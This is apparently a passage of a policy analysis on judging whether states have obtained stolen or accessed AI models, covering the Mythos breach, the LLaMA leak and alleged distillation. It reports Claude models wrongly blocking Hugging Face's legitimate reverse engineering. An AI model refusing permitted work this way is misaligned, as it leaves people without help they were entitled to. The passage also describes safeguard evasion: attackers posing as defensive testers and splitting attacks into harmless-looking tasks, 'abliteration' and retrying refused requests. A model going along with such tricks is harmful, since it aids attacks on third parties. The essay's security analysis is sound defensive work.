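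### Where the rules help and where they fall short

The rules make officials act quickly, and they guard against wishful thinking. A clerk who cannot find a key has an incentive to believe it was shredded, but under the U.S. Air Force instruction the key counts as compromised unless someone recorded its destruction. The investigator gathers the facts and recommends a verdict, and a separate authority decides. The Department of Defense likewise bars anyone involved in an incident from leading the inquiry. In the Mythos case, the public had to rely mostly on Anthropic's account of its own investigation. A laboratory could separate these roles at little cost by bringing in an outside evaluator.

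The rules are much less useful for distinguishing degrees of suspicion. In the earlier example, the chance of a second intruder was about 1 per cent after a thorough search that found nothing, and about 18 per cent after a poor one. An evaluator would have to choose "compromise cannot be ruled out" in both cases, although a government might reasonably respond to them quite differently.

These rules also mostly ignore the harm of wrongly presuming a compromise. The Air Force lets officials decline to replace a key, and the Department of Defense has them consider the cost of countermeasures, but no evaluator has to consider what harm a mistaken verdict would do. For a key, this omission usually matters little, because the mistake leads only to some unnecessary new keys. But if a government suspected that an AI model had been compromised, it might take the model away from everyone, including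 defenders such as Mozilla. That would hurt defenders most if the suspicion was correct, since they would lose the model while a hostile state kept using its copy.

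## Estimating whether a state also has the model

When an investigation cannot show whether a state got in, planners have to estimate how likely it is. Most people start from the fact that somebody else got in. From that starting point, David Lindner concluded in April 2026 that China had Mythos, while OpenAI executives concluded after an intrusion in 2023 that they had no national security problem.

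### From a chat group to China

Lindner's conclusion depends on three unstated assumptions: that China wanted the model, that its hackers were at least as capable as a Discord group, and that they tried a working route while it was open. Few people would dispute the first two, but Lindner offered no support for the third.

Quiroz-Gutierrez paraphrased Lindner as thinking it likely that American adversaries had access, which is more cautious and easier to defend than Lindner's own "already". Lindner was also unsure how much of the danger attributed to Mythos was real and how much was marketing, but a foreign agency that believed the marketing would have wanted the model either way.

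Pia Hüsch, a research fellow at the British think tank RUSI, made an argument that does not depend on China. *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating* (Hart, 2026) reported that Hüsch thought the incident showed "how wide the circle of people who may be able to do this is", even without sophisticated means. She added that many kinds of actor would want such a model and that some of them had a lot of money.

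Hüsch's point is partly about how many organisations might get in. Suppose twenty organisations each have a 5 per cent chance, and their chances are unrelated. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. But some of the twenty would be criminals or rival companies, so this is not the chance that a hostile state has the model. Their chances are also probably related, because they all face the same defences. If the route is closed to one, it is probably closed to most of the others, which would make the chance that at least one succeeds lower than 64 per cent.

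### How a state could get the model

A state could get the model by breaking in independently through the same weakness the amateurs used, or it could get the model from the amateurs. Lindner and Hüsch both had independent entry in mind. The likelihood of independent entry depends on the weakness, and it does not require the state to know that the amateurs exist.

The chance that a state gets the model from the first intruder depends much more on who that person is. A state could pay for a copy or a login, recruit the intruder, or hack the intruder's computer, which is probably much less secure than the developer's servers. The state must first find the intruder, which is easier if the intruder boasts in chat groups.

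Authoritarian governments often work with hackers outside their own agencies. *Hand and Glove*, a study by the German research institute SWP, names Russia, China and North Korea as examples. It finds signs that the divide between state and non-state hackers is collapsing as governments try to control the hacking skills available to them at home and abroad. A hacker living under one of these governments may not be free to refuse its request for a stolen model. An American hobbyist could refuse, but a foreign intelligence service could still hack or deceive them.

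A state also has more time to find the intruder if the weights leaked than if only access to the model did. A state that first heard of the Discord group from Bloomberg had little time to make an offer before Anthropic revoked the access. Someone with a copy of the weights could sell it to several buyers over several years, and each buyer could pass it on.

### When amateur success is good evidence

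An amateur's success is good evidence that a state also got in independently if the route needed little skill and stayed open for a long time. It is poor evidence if the route needed a particular insider or closed quickly.

On the skill required, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told Hart that the industry had been dealing with failures like the Mythos breach for twenty years. Hart noted that educated guesses about locations are a standard hacking technique, and that the Mercor breach was public before Mythos came out. *Security Leaders Discuss the Claude Mythos Breach* (Alger, 2026) quotes Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, listing the requirements as "a contractor, a URL pattern, and a Day-One guess". Of these three, a state with the Mercor data would have lacked only the contractor.

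The longer a route to the model stays open, the more likely a state is to find it. If a state had a 5 per cent chance each week of finding an open route, it would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding it within two weeks and a 93 per cent chance within a year. The Discord group reportedly used Mythos for two or three weeks. Foreign agencies may have started looking earlier, because Fortune reported the model's existence before Anthropic announced it, but they could have used this route only while it led to a running model.

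The inference is also weaker when the target is famous. Tim Mackey of the software security company Black Duck told Alger that Anthropic's marketing of Mythos was effectively a challenge to hackers. When many amateurs try to get into the same system, one may succeed through luck or an unusual personal connection even if the system is well defended, so that success is weaker evidence that the route was easy.

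### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented and do not describe Mythos or any other real model. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the path to a model is easy. A state has a 60 per cent chance of getting in if the path is easy and a 10 per cent chance if it is hard. For amateurs, the chances are 30 per cent and 2 per cent. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 imaginary models.

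| | Easy path | Hard path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| A state gets in | 1,800 | 700 | 2,500 |
| Amateurs get in | 900 | 140 | 1,040 |
| Both get in | 540 | 14 | 554 |

A state has 2,500 of the 10,000 models, so before anyone detects an intruder, the chance that a state has the leaked model is 25 per cent. Amateurs entered 1,040 of the models, and a state also has 554 of those. If investigators find amateurs inside, the chance therefore rises to about 53 per cent.

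The amateurs' success matters only because it suggests that the path was easy. They are fifteen times as likely to succeed on an easy path as on a hard one, so finding them inside raises the chance that the path was easy from 30 to about 87 per cent. An easy path would also have helped the state get in.

Now suppose the easy path also required an insider, and the amateurs happened to have one. A state would have to find its own, so its chance on an easy path falls from 0.6 to 0.3. This lowers the starting figure from 25 to 16 per cent. If investigators then find the amateurs, the figure rises to about 27 per cent. The effect of finding them is the rise from 16 per cent, because the original 25 per cent assumed that no insider was needed.

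The example can also include Mackey's point about famous targets. If ten groups of amateurs try separately, each with the original chances, at least one will get in on about 97 per cent of easy paths and 18 per cent of hard ones. Finding that one group got in then raises the chance of state access from 25 per cent to only about 45 per cent.

No version of the example supports Lindner's certainty. Even if a state never failed on an easy path, the chance that it had the model would be about 88 per cent, because amateurs sometimes get through hard paths too. Lindner could be as confident as he is only if the state could get into nearly everything, and in that case the Discord group's success would add little evidence.

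The calculation assumes that, once we know whether the path is easy or hard, the amateurs' success and the state's success are independent. In other words, neither party helps or hinders the other, and nothing else links their chances. This could be wrong in several ways:

- The state may get the model from the amateurs. If a state that failed to enter independently had a 10 per cent chance of doing this, the 53 per cent would become about 58.
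- Both may depend on the same stolen data. If criminals had sold the Mercor files widely, the amateurs' success would be a sign that the files were in circulation and that a state might have them too.
- Clumsy amateurs may set off an alarm, and the developer may close the route before a state finds it.

### Careful intruders leave fewer traces

Investigators see careless intruders more often than careful ones. The Discord group became public knowledge because one of its members talked to a reporter, which intelligence services try to prevent by hiring discreet people. *Here to stay*, a 2023 report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, found that Chinese hackers typically seek long-term access, while Russian ones more often aim at disruption and North Korean ones at money. Intruders who want to stay for years have good reason to avoid being noticed in the first fortnight. The report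 also found that China had reorganised its hacking forces partly to make attacks harder to attribute.

In the example, the probability that a state also has the model was 53 per cent. If investigators search the records for signs of a state intruder and find nothing, that probability falls to about 5 per cent if the search would catch a careful intruder 95 times in 100, but only to about 51 per cent if it would catch one 10 times in 100. The quality of the search can matter more than anything inferred from the amateurs, so a developer with good logs should search them before debating what a chat group's success implies.

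The skill of careful intruders is no reason to raise the estimate when a search finds no traces. If a state would leave no traces, finding none is uninformative, and the estimate should stay where it was before the search. Someone who treats an empty log as a sign of Chinese skill has made the claim that China has the model impossible to refute.

### The opposite inference at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report carried by The Star. The intrusion therefore exposed information about methods but not model weights.

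OpenAI executives told employees about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023, and Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* adds that they told the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They thought the hacker was a private person and knew of no link to a foreign state, so they did not treat the intrusion as a threat to national security or report it to the FBI or any other police agency.

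Some employees drew the opposite conclusion. GZERO Media's *Oh btw OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* reports that they worried that if a private individual could get in, a foreign adversary such as China could too. Lindner reasoned in much the same way three years later, but the employees were more careful. They claimed only that China could get in, while he said that it had.

The executives had some grounds for relief. When they first found the intrusion, the intruder could have been a spy, so learning that this was probably not the case made state access less likely than it had seemed. A private person without government ties is also less likely to hand the material to a state. But the executives' reasoning did not address whether a state had broken in independently. To judge that, they should have compared what they now knew with what they knew before the intrusion, when they had no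 sign that an outsider could read the forum. Discovering that a lone hacker could do so should have made them more worried about states. In the worked example, finding an amateur inside can never lower the chance of independent state entry, as long as states are at least as likely to succeed on easy paths as on hard ones.

OpenAI also relied on having no known evidence of a foreign connection, but a company is badly placed to look for such evidence. The FBI might have recognised the hacker or the method, or known of a foreign service using the same weakness. By not calling the FBI, OpenAI gave up its best chance to test its belief that the hacker had no foreign connection.

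After the 2023 breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager at OpenAI who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, wrote to the board. He argued that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He later said on a podcast that OpenAI's security would not protect key secrets if foreign actors infiltrated the company. His objection was about how easily secrets could be stolen, so it held regardless of who the hacker was.

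OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He said it was for leaking other information and called the dismissal politically motivated. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She said OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Matt Knight, its head of security, said the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT. Neither said in these statements whether a state could have read the same forum.

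The stakes also looked lower then. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the New York Times in 2024 that someone else owning her company's latest model would probably not be hugely harmful to society. An executive who held that view in 2023 might reasonably have spent less effort on a stolen forum discussion than Anthropic would spend on Mythos. But the reason OpenAI's executives reportedly gave was about who the thief was, not how much harm the theft would do.

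### What the public record shows about stolen weights

The example started from an invented 25 per cent. The obvious starting point for a real estimate is how often states have taken AI models before.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review by more than 100 experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The following autumn, Alper wrote for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that there were few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights. The two statements may differ only in what they count. The leaks from Meta and Mistral that RAND listed in 2024 apparently began with people who had received the weights with permission, so some would call them leaks rather than thefts.

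Several thefts could have happened without any being publicly confirmed. If each theft had a one in ten chance of becoming public within a few years (another invented figure), there would be a 59 per cent chance that none of five thefts had become public, and a 12 per cent chance that none of twenty had. The lack of confirmed thefts therefore makes it unlikely that states have been stealing weights every month, but it is only weak evidence against two or three thefts. Companies can also keep intrusions secret, as OpenAI did for more than a year after one in 2023.

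Members of Congress have been trying to get better figures. In April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies to ask how they detected Chinese espionage, managed insiders and secured sensitive information about their models, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards*. They also asked how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights and how that number had changed, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). They requested answers by 20 May. In August the Office of Senator Banks (2026) published further questions, including how hard it would be for China to steal the weights of companies' most powerful undisclosed models.

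In letters dated 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights. This request bears more directly on base rates. Khanna warned that if China stole the weights of an advanced model, the American lead in AI could vanish at a click. The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no company appears to have published an answer to Khanna or the senators.

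Data on attempts would help even if every known attempt had failed. If the companies had caught dozens, planners could assume that states were trying to steal weights, and would need to estimate how many attempts the companies had missed. If the companies had monitored well and caught none, states might be less interested in weights than Khanna fears, or might be getting what they want in other ways.

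### Espionage that did not need the weights

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied hundreds of confidential files to a personal account, mostly between May 2022 and the spring of 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. According to prosecutors, he avoided detection by pasting material into a note-taking program on his work laptop and converting the notes to PDFs. While still working at Google, he founded a startup in China. Google discovered most of the copying only around the end of 2023, after learning that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing.

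In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Under American law, economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents, but not that the government ordered it. The case is therefore consistent with a state getting secrets from someone who took them for his own reasons. It also supports the view that a quiet insider can go undetected longer than a noisy outsider, because Ding had legitimate access to much of what he took and his copying went unnoticed for many months. But he took no model weights, so this is not a case of a stolen model.

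In the clearest public case of a state's hackers using an American model, the hackers used hosted access and did not steal the model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security company doing defensive tests, broke the attack into small tasks that looked harmless, and had the model do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. They succeeded against a few targets. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days and banned the accounts.

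Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and outside researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail to check its account. If that account is right, Chinese state hackers were willing to send hostile requests to a model whose developer could watch them, which counts against the idea that spies would avoid hosted models for fear of exposure. The case is also one example of a developer catching a state group, but that group was attacking dozens of organisations, and a state that only tested a model or asked it about code would have been harder to spot.

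Chinese users can reach models on general sale without breaking in. Resellers known as "transfer stations" pass requests on to American models while hiding where they come from, according to the September advisory from American agencies that Help Net Security described. The agencies alleged that by mid-2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI had collected billions of tokens of output from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Michael Kratsios of the White House said in July the government had evidence that Moonshot, another Chinese company, had improperly used American models to build its latest one. China has rejected claims that its developers use distillation unfairly.

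The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress in AI rested on capabilities extracted from American models. The report has a classified annex, so officials with clearance may start their estimates from evidence the public lacks.

These allegations mostly concern companies, and a government does not automatically have the access its companies have. But they suggest an easier way for a state to get much of what it wants. Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace argued to Alger that attackers need a capable enough system, not Mythos in particular. If she is right, a state with a good model of its own has less reason to risk an operation against Anthropic, and is less likely to have taken Mythos than its ability alone would suggest. It might still want Mythos to learn what the model could find in the state's own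 systems.

### A newer case, and where to start

The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026 may have come closer to a theft of weights than anything at the large laboratories, because the intruders in the earlier one reached partly built models. According to UNN, they used the company's internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. The later attack, on 24 October, went through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's servers, and the attackers obtained tens of thousands of files. UNN's account does not establish that anyone copied a complete set of weights. Nobody has been identified as responsible for the later attack, so the case is not yet evidence for or against state theft.

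The starting estimate should depend on what leaked. If a model is on general sale, planners can be nearly certain that a determined state can use it through resellers or false accounts, even without a leak. A restricted hosted model such as Mythos is harder to judge. The GTG-1002 case shows that state hackers want this kind of access, but they got it through accounts on a public product. To use Mythos, they would have needed to get past the list of approved users. The White House's suspicion in June that a China-linked group had done so would raise the estimate if the evidence were good.

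For weights, the public record supports a lower starting estimate, mainly because amateurs who get hold of something valuable tend to show it off. An empty record is weak evidence about careful states, but if laboratories often left easy paths to their weights, some hobbyist would probably have taken a set and posted it by now. Easy paths to the weights of the best-guarded models are therefore probably rare. In the worked example, cutting the chance of an easy path from 30 to 5 per cent lowers the starting chance of state access from 25 to about 13 per cent. If investigators then found amateurs with the weights, that chance would rise to about 32 per cent. This is two and a half times the chance planners would have given the day before, though still well below what Lindner claimed.

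## What a state could do with a copy, an account or a set of outputs

Planners who have estimated the chance that a state has a model also need to judge how much the model would help it. This depends on whether the state has the weights, an account or a set of outputs.

### Running a copied model

Anyone who wants to run a copied model needs enough memory to hold its weights. In March 2023 a user loaded the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, which has 7 billion weights, into about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023). A good gaming computer has that much. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Forkast (2026). At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes, which would fill about 70 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the model needs more memory while it runs.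 Storing each weight in half a byte reduces the number to about 18 chips but loses some accuracy. American developers tend not to publish the sizes of their closed models, so Kimi K3 is only a rough guide to what a thief would need for Mythos.

Few hobbyists own dozens of such chips, but most governments could buy or rent them. A state's supply of chips matters more if it wants to use the model widely. Seventy chips might serve a small intelligence unit, but running thousands of copies at once would take tens of thousands. American export rules limit how many of the best chips China can buy.

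The thief also needs serving code, the software that spreads the weights across many chips and runs each request through them. Free versions exist for openly published models, but someone would have to adapt them to a design the developer had kept secret. This takes engineers who have run large models before, and China has plenty at companies like Moonshot and DeepSeek. A government without its own AI industry might have to hire some abroad or trade its copy to a state that had them.

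Once a state is running the copy, most of the developer's safeguards are gone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that monitoring, bans and classifiers (separate programs that screen requests) all require control over access to the model. The copy keeps the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but the institute considers that training often easy to reverse.

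One popular method, "abliteration", finds the internal activity that leads a model to refuse and suppresses it. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, said in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under that word. Modifying the model is sometimes unnecessary. When the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of UK AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just tried again a few times.

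Anthropic has found people using Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons, and it banned and reported their accounts. If the same people had run stolen weights on their own computers, Anthropic would not have seen their requests.

An intelligence agency that already had accounts on the same model would value this privacy, because it could give its own copy secret documents and ask about specific targets. The agency would also avoid the refusals that hinder even legitimate users. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, Claude models wrongly blocked its reverse engineering as an attack, so the company used open-weight models.

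### LLaMA, from restricted release to public download

*Runaway LLaMA* recounts that on 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial research licence. Meta promised to decide on applications case by case. In a blog post that Vice quoted, the company said it had chosen the licence to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

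About a week later someone posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, where people who download a file also share pieces of it with others, so no central server holds the only copy. Users soon put LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face as well. Meta sent takedown requests, which can remove a file from a website but not from the computers of people who already downloaded it.

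On 6 June, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask about the leak. They wrote that Meta's vetting and safeguards appeared to have been minimal, and that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

The senators' use of "anyone" covered hostile governments. Planners could treat the files as available to every state, as they could with an open-weight model, even if they never learned which governments had downloaded them.

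In late 2024, news reports described Chinese researchers, some of them at military institutes, who had built a tool for military intelligence work on a Llama model with 13 billion weights. They could have downloaded a model of that size without the 2023 leak of the original Llama, because Meta openly released Llama 2 in July of that year. Meta's terms forbade military use but didn't prevent the download. The reports are good evidence that military researchers in China use American weights when they can get them, but they don't show that the leak gave the researchers anything they couldn't have got otherwise.

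If the 4chan user who posted the LLaMA files had kept them private, nobody could have said whether China had them. But the case suggests that this kind of uncertainty may not last, because one person with a copy can make it public in an afternoon.

### What an account allows before the developer closes it

A state with hosted access can use the model without needing its own chips. Bengio and colleagues noted that, according to AI companies, state-associated groups already use AI tools to help with cyber operations. GTG-1002, for example, used Claude in attacks in 2025.

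Tests give some idea of what a well-prepared operator might achieve in a short time. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports how well models attacked a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest American models completed 28.5 steps on average. Another test gave each model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Those American models found a way to run code of their choice in about half the cases.

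The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, and no defenders were watching the simulated network, so an intruder with an ordinary account would probably do worse. Money would hardly be an obstacle, though. UK AISI put the cost of one long run on the same network at about $85 for two of Anthropic's earlier models, so a hundred attempts would cost about $8,500. The Discord group had Mythos for two or three weeks, and professional hackers who got past the safeguards could have learned a great deal in that time.

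Any working attacks the team had saved would remain useful after the developer closed the account. But the team could no longer ask the model to repair an attack that stopped working or to plan the next stage. The developer would also have a record of the team's targets and could warn them.

A state would also take a risk by using a model hosted abroad to check its own defences. To have Mythos search Chinese government software for flaws, Chinese officials would have to send the software to an American company's servers. Their own copy of the weights would be much better suited to that work.

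People use accounts for much besides hacking. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax used Claude Code to write and analyse software for its own business, and tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. Such a user gets ordinary engineering help and can also store the answers as training material.

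### How distillation works

In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents from November 2026, the news agency describes a small project that shows the steps. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published it in November 2024:

1. They put questions to a strong model, the "teacher", and stored its answers. Their teacher was OpenAI's o1.
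2. They selected about 5,000 of the answers.
3. They had a cheaper model, GPT-4o mini, translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages.
4. They trained a "student", Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, on these examples. In this kind of training, a program adjusts the student's weights so that, given a question, it becomes more likely to produce the teacher's answer.

Larger projects automate the work. Researchers at Alibaba used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models. Some collectors also try to extract the teacher model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before an answer, so that the student model can learn how to reach the answer as well as the answer itself. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams short of computing power because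 they can reuse one expensive query many times.

The student model learns only from the answers its trainers collected. It doesn't receive the teacher's weights or design, and its size and earlier training limit how much it can learn. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who relied too heavily on distillation would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

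Michael Kratsios of the White House took a similar view in his April memo. He wrote that the distilled models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But they don't replicate the American models' full capabilities, according to the summary of the memo in Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

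Kimi K3 may be an example of this. The American agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on the Chrome test, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3 did not manage to use any of the 41 flaws to run code of its choice. Yet Moonshot claims that it does better than Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

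The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the weakness at hacking. This is plausible because Fable was among the models that refused to help Hugging Face with reverse engineering. If a teacher model refuses to write attacks, its stored answers will contain few for a student model to learn from. But Moonshot may also have had less computing power or chosen to focus on other skills, so the test doesn't show that distillation was the cause. If The Decoder is right, a state that wanted Mythos for its hacking ability would gain much less from a store of everyday answers than from a copy of the weights.

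The teacher model's safety behavior doesn't carry over either, unless the trainers choose to copy it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests.

### What the agencies allege and how China answers

The NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

| Company | When | What the agencies allege |
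|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Used answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its models' programming and customer service |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Used Claude and Gemini models to improve the reasoning and programming of its M2 model |
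| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Used Claude and GPT models to improve the programming of its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |

Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies date DeepSeek's collection for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of teachers includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. R1 first came out in early 2025. DeepSeek has since released newer versions of both models, which might have used the later teachers, but in that case the agencies gave the wrong period. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download. These slips don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on any single line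 of the lists.

Other evidence supports the broad picture. Lawfare noted that Google has reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, in addition to the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic alleged. The papers that Reuters reviewed are stronger evidence in one way, because Chinese researchers wrote them and had no reason to help the American case. They show that people in China openly train models on the answers of American models, but not that they use disguised accounts to do it. For that claim, the public mostly has to trust American companies and agencies.

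The agencies' wording, "likely with Chinese government awareness", leaves open whether the government receives what the companies collect. Reuters found no document in which the Chinese government told companies to distil American models, but it did find a January 2026 policy in which eight Chinese agencies supported distillation for industrial uses. American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026, so Beijing knew of the complaint by then.

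The distinction between the companies and the state matters less for planners because Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek have published the weights of several of their best models. The Chinese government, like any other, can download those models and use whatever skills they gained from American ones. The stored answers from the American models could be more useful, for example to train a model for a purpose the companies had no interest in, but there is no public evidence that the Chinese government has them.

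China's Ministry of Commerce answered the agencies on 9 September, the day after they published. In its statement, translated in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use. It accused Washington of double standards, saying that American developers had reported distilling Chinese models extensively. It also objected to user agreements that exclude whole regions, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

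The ministry is right that distillation is a normal technique, and the American agencies agree. But the ministry did not address the agencies' more specific charge that the companies used proxies and shared subscriptions to get around the terms of service. The comparison with American developers is also weaker if those developers distilled models that Chinese companies had published for others to build on. Chinese officials went a little further in private. They told the Americans in Chengdu that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm commitment.

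People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one of several factors, along with better engineering and model design. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, according to AP, that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." Even if he is right, Chinese models may still be only a few months behind.

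### How long a stolen model stays ahead

If a state can soon download an equally good model, a stolen one gives it only a temporary advantage. Researchers estimate how long that advantage lasts by finding when closed models first matched the score of the best open-weight model.

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged behind the leading models by an average of four months since January. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of general ability into one score, the average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores are uncertain, however. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with a margin of error from about 148 to 159. That range includes the 158.2 scored by GPT-5.5, which was released three days later.

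The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. An October 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, Z.AI's latest model and the leading open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber ability. UK AISI had found that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks that each need a particular skill. The model was almost seven months behind on simulated attacks that need many steps in sequence, but the institute trusts this result less because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. For most of 2025 the institute had measured lags of six to ten months, so the gap appears to have narrowed.

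These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a four-month lag on public tests would be closer to eight months. According to the same analysis, the gap could also be overstated, because some outside companies that run open-weight models for testers may run them badly.

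If Chinese developers have been distilling American models on the scale the agencies allege, the gap between Chinese and American models depends partly on outputs that have already leaked. Without those outputs, Chinese models might be further behind, and a stolen copy of an American model would then be more useful, and for longer.

A simple model shows how quickly the value falls. Suppose that open-weight models catch up with a stolen model L months after its release, and that its lead over them shrinks steadily until then. Add up the lead month by month. A thief who gets the copy running t months after release enjoys

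(1 − t/L)²

of the total that a thief would have enjoyed from the first day. The delay t includes the time needed to find chips and adapt the serving code.

| Copy starts running | If the lag is 4 months | If the lag is 6 months | If the lag is 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| On release day | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 month later | 56% | 69% | 77% |
| 3 months later | 6% | 25% | 39% |
| 5 months later | 0% | 3% | 14% |

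With a six-month lag, an account that works for the first two weeks captures about 16 per cent of the total. By this measure the Discord group, which reportedly built websites, had about a sixth of what a copy of Mythos would have given it. A thief who took the weights of an unreleased model would gain more than anyone in the table, because the lead would begin before the release.

The formula understates what a capable state could gain. Spies who use a few months' advantage to enter a network may remain there for years after everyone else has caught up. A copy also stays useful for as long as companies and governments rely on the same model, since its holder can search in private for requests that make the model misbehave. But the formula overstates the gain for most states, because it is based on a state making full use of its copy immediately, which few could do.

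Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models catch up with it in six or seven months, a state that copied the weights that day would lose its lead by early November. UK AISI cautions against assuming this, because Mythos and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and its figures don't predict whether open-weight developers can repeat them. UK AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 in July and found it still far behind the leading American models at writing attacks.

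For some jobs, though, a state no longer needs a leaked model. Epoch AI reported at the end of October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, and each attack needed only one click from the victim.

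## Deciding which precautions to take on a suspicion

After planners estimate how likely a state is to have a model and how much harm it could do, they still have to consider how burdensome each precaution would be. A suspicion may justify an easy precaution but not a burdensome one.

### Weighing the cost against the loss averted

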